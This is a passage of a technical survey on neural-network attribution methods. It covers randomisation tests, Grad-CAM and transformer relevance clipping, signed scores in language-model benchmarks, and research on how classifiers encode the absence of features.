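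They also proposed a test that measures how much more disordered a map's scores become when the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing two maps. They tested ten methods this way on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best.

Whether a method passes the randomisation test can also depend on whether researchers keep the signs of its scores. Binder and colleagues cite a finding that integrated gradients passes with signed scores but fails with absolute values. The method multiplies by the difference between input and reference, so a bright pixel on a black reference still tends to get a large score when the weights are random, but the sign of that score is random. Taking absolute values removes the random signs and leaves an outline of the image. DeepLIFT multiplies by the same difference, so its result may also depend on whether the signs are kept.

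Some recent tests still ignore the sign of the scores. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* randomises ten layers and subtracts the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation from 1. If only the sign of every score changed, this measure would be zero, the same as for two identical maps.

The choice of similarity measure also matters for positive-only maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map with no negative values whose cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963 after full randomisation. But its ranking of image patches was negatively correlated with the original ranking, and the top tenth of patches overlapped no more than expected by chance. Smooth positive maps almost automatically have a high cosine similarity. For example, the cosine similarity between (10, 11) and (11, 10) is 0.995, although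 the order is reversed. This is less of a problem for the third test by Sixt and colleagues, because its random vectors start with both positive and negative values.

*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the top-down test in 2026 and again found that some LRP maps keep much of their structure in a fully random network. It also compared the routes that relevance takes through the network before and after randomization. Its distance measure is 0 if the routes and their probabilities are identical and 1 if no routes are shared. This distance rose sharply as soon as the first layer was randomized, even for images whose maps barely changed. The backward calculation therefore responds to the weights, but adding up all the routes that end at the same pixel can hide the difference.

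## Clipping after the gradient: Grad-CAM and transformer relevance maps

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) keeps negative signals throughout the backward pass and sets negative values to zero only once, in the finished map. Researchers later applied similar clipping in every attention layer of transformers. Where the clipping happens determines whether a user can recover the negative evidence.

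### Grad-CAM's final ReLU

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. Units there respond to things like object parts, but each still has a position in the image. In VGG-16, the feature maps at this layer are grids of 14 by 14 values. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the true gradient of the class's logit y with respect to every value Aₖ(i, j) in each feature map k.
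2. Average this gradient over the map's Z positions to get one weight per map, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the weighted maps and apply a ReLU: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The weight αₖ is negative if the feature lowers the logit. Suppose that, for the class "dog", a map that detects snouts has a weight of 3 and a map that detects whiskers has a weight of −2:

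| Position | Snout map | Whisker map | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Cat's face | 1 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whiskers still reduce the score at the dog's face from 12 to 10. But the cat's face, which is evidence against "dog", gets the same score as the wall.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only features with a positive influence on the class. Negative pixels, they argue, probably belong to other categories. To test this, they kept the part of each map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with the true location of the object:

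| Version | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| With guided backpropagation's rule in the backward pass | 59.14% |
| With the deconvnet's rule in the backward pass | 83.95% |

A cut-off at 15% of the maximum already excludes every negative value, so the ReLU should make almost no difference on the raw maps. The higher error in the second row is therefore weaker support for the ReLU than it seems. The software probably shifted the unclipped maps to start at zero before it applied the cut-off. In the example, this would change the scores to 15, 0 and 5, so the wall would pass the cut-off of 2.25. The higher error would then come from the rescaling, not from the negative evidence.

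Guided backpropagation's rule slightly improved localisation but made the maps worse at distinguishing classes. The test hardly measures how well they distinguish classes because, as the paper notes, most ImageNet photographs contain only one class.

A map of supporting evidence can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

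### Getting the negative part back

Selvaraju and colleagues also use Grad-CAM to find regions that are evidence against a class. They reverse the sign of the gradient in step 2 and leave the other steps unchanged. In the example, the weights become −3 and 2, and the map becomes (0, 5, 0), which highlights the cat's face. They call such a map a counterfactual explanation because removing the highlighted regions should make the network more confident in the class.

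If S is the weighted sum before the ReLU, the ordinary map is ReLU(S) and the reversed map is ReLU(−S). Subtracting the second from the first gives S, including its negative values. Leaving out the final ReLU gives S in one run.

This works at any depth because nothing clips the gradient during backpropagation. It doesn't work for guided backpropagation, where an input can be missing from the maps of both f and −f, as x₂ was in the example by Sundararajan and colleagues. Removing only guided backpropagation's last clip leaves the ones above it in place, and removing every clip gives the plain gradient.

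Unclipped Grad-CAM can still lose evidence in step 2. If a feature raises the logit in the left half of the image and lowers it equally in the right half, its average gradient is zero, so its map adds nothing to the sum.

### Why Guided Grad-CAM inherits the loss

A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map can show where the cat is, but it is too coarse to show that the cat's stripes led the network to predict "tiger cat". Guided Grad-CAM adds this detail by enlarging the map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map.

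Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so a pixel scores zero if either map is zero there. The Grad-CAM map removes regions that count against the class. Within the remaining regions, the product is still zero wherever guided backpropagation gave a pixel zero, including pixels whose evidence a backward gate blocked.

Leaving out Grad-CAM's ReLU does not solve the problem here. As explained earlier, negative values in a guided map do not reliably mark evidence against the class. A pixel with −5 in the Grad-CAM map and −2 in the guided map would get a product of +10, although it lies in a region that lowers the logit.

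The Grad-CAM factor makes the picture more specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for photographs that each contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

The researchers also compared the maps with the effect of covering each patch of the image on the network's output. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the two multiplied together. Multiplying by the guided map added fine detail but barely improved agreement with the network's behaviour.

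### A clip in every attention layer

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or image patches. In each attention layer, every token takes in information from the others, and an attention matrix A records how much it takes from each. Several "heads" compute such matrices in parallel. In many classifiers, a special class token collects the information for the final decision.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, compute one matrix per layer and multiply the matrices together:

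Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Here ∇A is the gradient of the class output with respect to the attention values, R is the LRP relevance of those values, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative products to zero. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own information. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) replaced R with A, which gives the positive part of gradient × attention, and extended the method to models that combine text and images.

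The 2020 paper justifies the clip only briefly, by saying that the positive products resemble positive relevance. Because the clip comes before the average over heads, it prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. The paper criticises an earlier method, rollout, for a similar problem, in which mixing positive and negative contributions gives tokens high scores when their contributions should have cancelled. If two heads have products of 0.3 and −0.5 for the same pair of tokens, their true average is −0.1, but the 2020 method averages 0.3 and 0 to get 0.15. A link that counts against the class on balance therefore gets a positive score. Grad-CAM would give 0, because it adds before it clips.

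Unlike Grad-CAM's ReLU, this clip cannot be removed without another change to the method. Suppose token m feeds token h with attention q, h feeds the class token with attention p, and the output is y = −2pqm. With p = q = 0.5 and m = 1, y is −0.5, and m is evidence against the class. Gradient × attention is −0.5 in both layers, so multiplying the layers gives +0.25, which has the wrong sign. Each gradient already includes the effect of all the layers above, so the product counts the same minus sign twice. The clip avoids this error by giving m a score of 0. A signed version would need a different way of combining the layers.

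Like the z+ rule, the method multiplies matrices without negative entries. But its matrices contain the gradient of the chosen class, so they can differ from class to class. Chefer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by masking the lowest-scoring pixels first and measuring how much accuracy remained. Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one raised the method's score from 54.16 to 55.04, while LRP's stayed at 43.49. The change is small but in the direction expected of a class-sensitive method.

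The ablations in the two papers do not measure the effect of clipping. The 2020 paper removes the gradient or uses a single layer. Removing the gradient reduced overlap with object outlines from 61.95% to 59.88%. The 2021 paper varies the normalisation and the rules for combining layers. The masking test could measure the effect, because signed scores would rank evidence against the class below irrelevant patches, whereas clipped scores tie the two.

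### Networks without an on-off gate

Many transformers use smooth functions in place of ReLUs. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z and has a similar shape. The forward gate is then no longer a choice between 0 and 1:

| z | Slope of ReLU | GELU output | Slope of GELU | Φ(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
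| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

With GELU, a unit with a negative pre-activation still passes some signal. The slope there can be negative, so the activation function can change the signal's sign. DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier can also be negative. For example, GELU falls by 0.11 between z = −2 and z = −1, so the multiplier is −0.11.

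None of this forces a method to discard negative signals. The deconvnet's rule, max(0, s), does not depend on the activation function. Guided backpropagation would also have to specify whether it clips the signal before or after multiplying by the slope. The order makes no difference with a ReLU, but with GELU at z = −1, a signal of +1 becomes −0.08 if the clip comes first and 0 if it comes second. In a network that uses only GELU, Captum's ReLU hooks have nothing to attach to, so its "guided backpropagation" would return the plain gradient.

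Positive-only relevance rules also carry over to transformers. A GELU unit can output −0.16, which a weight of −2 turns into a contribution of +0.32. The original z+ rule would exclude this contribution because it assumes that activations are never negative. Chefer and colleagues therefore keep a contribution if the product of activation and weight is positive, and drop it if the product is negative.

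*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both signs when it traces which units in a language model contributed to its output. It uses a rule called RelP, which treats the factor Φ(z) in GELU, or the sigmoid in SiLU, as a constant in the backward pass. This multiplier always lies between 0 and 1, so the activation function cannot reverse a sign. ADAG also uses the signs to group units by function. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

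### Signed scores in language models in 2026

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the methods score parts of a language model, such as attention heads, instead of words in the input. The benchmark has 12 combinations of task and model, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer and serves as the reference.

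The test keeps the highest-scoring components and gives the rest the values they take on the counterfactual prompt. It has two measures:

- **CPR** is the average share of the logit difference between the two answers that remains, over sets of different sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25.
- **Compactness** measures how often the model still prefers the right answer, with more weight on small sets.

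The table gives averages on the validation set, with whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary units between attention layers) as the components:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference from reference | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
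| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to transformers) | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) | 2.06 | 0.48 |

The gap between the first five methods comes from where they measure the gradient. The first measures it only at the actual prompt, while the others measure it along the path from the reference. The reference cannot explain the gap, because all five multiply by the same difference from it. Ten steps were much better than five, unlike in the MNIST experiment. Expected gradients did as well as integrated gradients while using a tenth of the backward passes, because it takes only one random point on the path per example.

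The gap also depends on the task. In further tests on Llama, the local gradient had a CPR of 0.14 on an addition task, compared with 1.20 for integrated gradients. On a subject-verb agreement task, the scores were 1.21 and 1.25.

A CPR above 1 means the reduced model favours the right answer more strongly than the full model. This can happen when the test replaces components that were working against the answer, so the benchmark gives higher scores to methods that rank such components last. It could therefore measure how much clipping in the backward pass lowers a method's score, but none of the methods compared clips there.

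MAttr, the most successful method, learns its scores by training. At each step, it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer. The first step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients with the mean subtracted. Without further training, this version had a CPR of 1.33 and a compactness of 0.47, so training mainly improved CPR.

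MAttr's scores only rank the components. Adding the same number to every score does not change the ranking, so a negative score does not mean that a component is evidence against the answer.

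## Evidence from what is absent: a limit that signed scores share

An attribution method that keeps negative scores can still miss part of the reason for a prediction. A network may predict "Irish setter" partly because the photograph does not contain a spaniel's snout, but an attribution map of that photograph has no snout to mark. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) studies how image classifiers use missing features. Even a signed method such as integrated gradients, in its usual form, does not show these features. Negative scores computed on other images can reveal them.

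### Encoded absences

The definition by Hesse and colleagues compares two versions of an input x, one with a certain concept and one without it. A concept here is a family of input patterns that affect a unit in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. A unit encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of x, if

activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without the concept).

A network needs two things to build such a unit:

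- **A positive source**, which activates the unit when the concept is missing. This can be another feature, an average over the layer below or simply the bias.
- **A negative weight** from a unit that detects the concept.

The formula y = 2a − 3b has both. Let a measure how much the coat looks like a setter's, let b measure the presence of a spaniel's snout, and let y be the logit for "Irish setter". With a reference of zero, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give these scores:

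| Photograph | Output | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout present (a = 4, b = 1) | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Snout absent (a = 4, b = 0) | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The second photograph gains 3 points from the absence of a snout, but its scores don't show this. They still add up to the correct total, so they pass a completeness check. A reference with b = 1 would give b a score of +3, but to choose it you would have to know in advance which concept was missing.

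Signed scores work well when the inhibiting feature is in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that a highly active unit can inhibit a network's output, and that the sign of the unit's contribution reveals this but its activation alone does not. An inactive unit makes no contribution, so it has no sign to read.

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) look for evidence of this kind in neural networks. They call it "pertinent negatives", a medical term for factors whose absence is necessary for a diagnosis. Hesse and colleagues object that, for images, this earlier work covers only handwritten digits and treats absence as black pixels. In an ordinary photograph, black pixels can be part of an object.

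### A motion detector built by hand

Some fruit fly neurons respond to rightward motion, while leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator grows larger in the fly's view, which produces motion in several directions at once. The inhibition helps the fly distinguish this pattern from simple rightward motion.

Hesse and colleagues built a small convolutional network on the same principle, known as the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector. Its input is two consecutive video frames. The first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames, with one channel for left-to-right motion and one for right-to-left motion, each followed by a ReLU. The first output subtracts the second channel from the first, and the second output averages them. If each motion that occurs has a strength of 1, the outputs are:

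| Sequence | Left-to-right channel | Right-to-left channel | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both directions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The higher output identifies the sequence in both rows. To explain the first output, the researchers applied integrated gradients to the left-to-right sequence and also looked for the image patch that activated the output most. Both methods showed only the left-to-right motion, and not that right-to-left motion would have cancelled the response. The same methods explained the second output correctly, because that output depends only on motion that is present.

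### A green pixel

Another small network was trained on 20,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Each image had 8 to 12 pixels coloured in mixtures of red and blue, and half the images also had one green pixel.

After training, one hidden channel responded to red and blue and the other to green. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight from the green one, as in the construction above. On an image without a green pixel, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, although these pixels carry no information about the class. A user who saw only this map would misunderstand what the network had learned.

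Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for patches that change the prediction when swapped between two images. It found the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence for one class, its absence for the other, or both.

Training did not always succeed, so the researchers ran it five times and reported the best network. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to encode an absence by itself, but not how often this happens.

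### Looking at other images

Hesse and colleagues propose computing the attribution for a class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. Concepts that count against the class are likely to appear in some of these images, where they receive negative scores. In the setter example, this means computing the attribution for "Irish setter" on the photograph with the snout, where b scores −3.

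The approach worked on both small networks. It gave negative scores to the right-to-left motion when explaining the motion detector's first output on the sequence with both directions, and to the green pixel when explaining "no green pixel" on an image that had one.

Unexpectedly, red and blue pixels also had negative scores for the "green pixel" output in the maps, even though both classes contain equal numbers of them. Because the network has no biases, only these pixels can push this output below zero when there is no green pixel.

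To check that the negative scores reflected a real effect, Hesse and colleagues added a green pixel to images without one. The average "no green pixel" output fell from 0.22 to −0.11, and the average amount of negative attribution rose from 0 to 10.44.

Hesse and colleagues also propose a change to feature visualisation, which produces pictures of what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual version, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates the unit. The resulting image contains as little as possible of anything that suppresses the unit. Hesse and colleagues instead search for the input with the lowest pre-activation. They use the pre-activation rather than the output because a ReLU turns every negative value into zero. In their experiments, they often picked the lowest-scoring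 patches from existing images instead of creating new ones.

Neither calculation is new. Olah and colleagues had noted that optimisation can also produce "a very negative example". Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, blame unspecific attribution maps mainly on the use of single logits as targets, and they compare maps for several classes on the same image. Hesse and colleagues use these calculations for a different purpose, to find concepts whose absence matters.

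### Which attribution methods can do this

Non-target attribution works only if the method keeps negative scores. If each input in the setter example passes through its own ReLU, guided backpropagation and the z+ rule give the snout a score of 0, the same score as in the photograph without the snout. Trying more photographs would not help, because the snout's weight is −3 in all of them. Absolute values show that the snout matters, but a reader could mistake it for evidence in favour of "Irish setter". Grad-CAM can be used for non-target attribution without its final ReLU, because the method clips nothing before that step.

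A signed method can still miss the snout if the positive source is absent from the other image. A hidden unit such as ReLU(a − b) then stays off along the whole path from a zero reference, and integrated gradients gives b a score of 0, as in the earlier example. For the method to detect the suppression, the other image has to contain both the suppressing concept and enough of something else to turn the unit on. The same problem can arise when explaining a logit, which has no ReLU of its own, because the hidden units below it usually do.

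### Inserting patches into photographs

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, questioned how much can be learned from images that minimise a unit. A ReLU discards large negative values, so learning negative weights merely to produce them would not help a network. Hamblin and colleagues recommended studying images that both excite and inhibit a unit, in which the negative weights prevent a response that would otherwise occur.

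The main ImageNet experiment by Hesse and colleagues creates roughly this situation. For each channel in a network's last convolutional layer, they took the 100 validation images that activated it most. They then pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's average activation:

| Patch inserted | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
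| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches also disturb the image, so the much larger drop in the last row must come from the content of the least activating patches. The difference between these patches and random ones was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 units in a vision transformer.

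The researchers also tested an earlier method that describes units with logical expressions, some of which contain a NOT. Patches showing the negated concept lowered activation no more than random patches did. In that method, NOT means only that a unit's active regions do not overlap with a concept in the data, which can happen without the concept suppressing the unit.

The averages probably overstate the effect on later layers. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, which is possible only before the ReLU. Some of the drop may therefore come from negative values in the corner that the ReLU would have set to zero.

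A test of the predictions themselves avoids this problem. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel in ResNet-50 and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses "setter" may also contain a spaniel, which is direct evidence for another class. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising, so that the patches could only suppress, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5% respectively. Suppression alone changes some predictions but accounts for only a small part of the 84%.

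Hesse and colleagues also examined the suppressing patches and found that channels important for one class often encoded the absence of features from similar classes. For example, one channel that helped to identify border collies was suppressed by patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. This would help to tell similar breeds apart. The evidence is three illustrated channels, for which the researchers chose three patches by hand from the eight least activating. The full sets were more mixed.

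Suppression can also have a less meaningful cause. Networks often represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition, and may use negative weights to cancel the resulting interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six inputs, a task that requires 12 hidden units for an exact solution. With fewer hidden units, inputs that were irrelevant to an output made both positive and negative contributions to it. A suppressing patch may therefore reflect how a network compresses information rather than which absences it treats as evidence.

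### A shortcut in skin-lesion images

Encoded absences matter when a network learns a misleading shortcut. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) reports that about half the non-cancerous images in ISIC, a widely used collection of skin-lesion photographs, contain a colourful patch. A network can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) blended such patches into melanoma images and found that the patches had the largest effect on classifiers trained on biased data.

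Hesse and colleagues made the shortcut stronger by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained a variant of ResNet-50 in three ways: normally, with a penalty on the patch's attribution for "benign", and with a penalty on its attributions for both "benign" and "malignant". The third version minimises

classification error + λ × (|A_benign| + |A_malignant|) / patch size,

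where each A is the integrated gradients attribution inside the patch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second version replaces the sum in brackets with 2|A_benign|, so that both have the same overall weight.

If training penalises only a patch's contribution to the "benign" logit, the network can still use the patch to lower the "malignant" logit. The classification depends on the difference between the two logits, so subtracting 4 from "malignant" has the same effect on it as adding 4 to "benign". A network that lowers "malignant" in this way has learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. In the attribution for "malignant" on a benign image, the patch then receives a negative score.

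The penalty uses only the size of the attribution, since any influence from the patch is unwanted. It therefore does not need the sign, but it would not work with a method that clips the negative score to zero.

The table shows average accuracy over the two classes. "Bias inverted" means that the malignant images had patches and the benign ones did not.

| Training | Same bias as in training | Bias inverted | No patches |
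|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Penalty for both classes | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

A network trained on images without patches also scored 0.81 on such images. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias, but the other results suggest that some of it remains. With the bias inverted, the debiased network still recognised only 43% of malignant lesions, up from 17% with the penalty for "benign" alone. It also still leaned towards "malignant" on images without patches, recognising 88% of malignant lesions and 74% of benign ones, compared with 77% and 84% for the network trained without the bias.

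The advantage over the one-sided penalty also appeared when only half the training images carried the bias, with accuracy on inverted data rising from 0.46 to 0.64. For a vision transformer, the gain was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60. In the main experiment, the researchers chose λ by its performance on unbiased data, which someone trying to repair a biased classifier may not have.

### Cost, noise and other kinds of model

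Non-target attribution needs more maps than ordinary attribution. It roughly doubled the computation in the skin-lesion experiment, which had only two classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, explaining every class on every image may be infeasible. Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the patches that activate a channel least, then computing attributions only on the images containing those patches. On ten such images per channel in ResNet-50, negative attribution averaged 178, compared with 112 on random images.

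The figure for random images is high, so a negative score does not prove that the network encodes an absence. Some random images may contain suppressing features, but gradients in deep networks are also noisy. In the skin-lesion experiment, malignant images without a patch already had an average negative attribution of 927 for "malignant", which rose to 1,469 when the researchers added a patch. They therefore recommend checking negative scores against the minimising patches. Inserting the suspected concept into an image is a more direct test, although editing a photograph to add or remove a concept always changes something else too.

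All the experiments by Hesse and colleagues use image classifiers, apart from the small motion detector. A related problem occurs in language models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws graphs of how features inside a model contribute to its answer, but by default these graphs include only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and facts suppress features that represent "can't answer". To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but the graph omits those features because they are inactive.

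Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an unknown one, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active in at least one of the two. As with non-target attribution, a different input reveals the missing feature. The researcher still has to choose a suitable pair of prompts, and any one prompt leaves tens of millions of features inactive.
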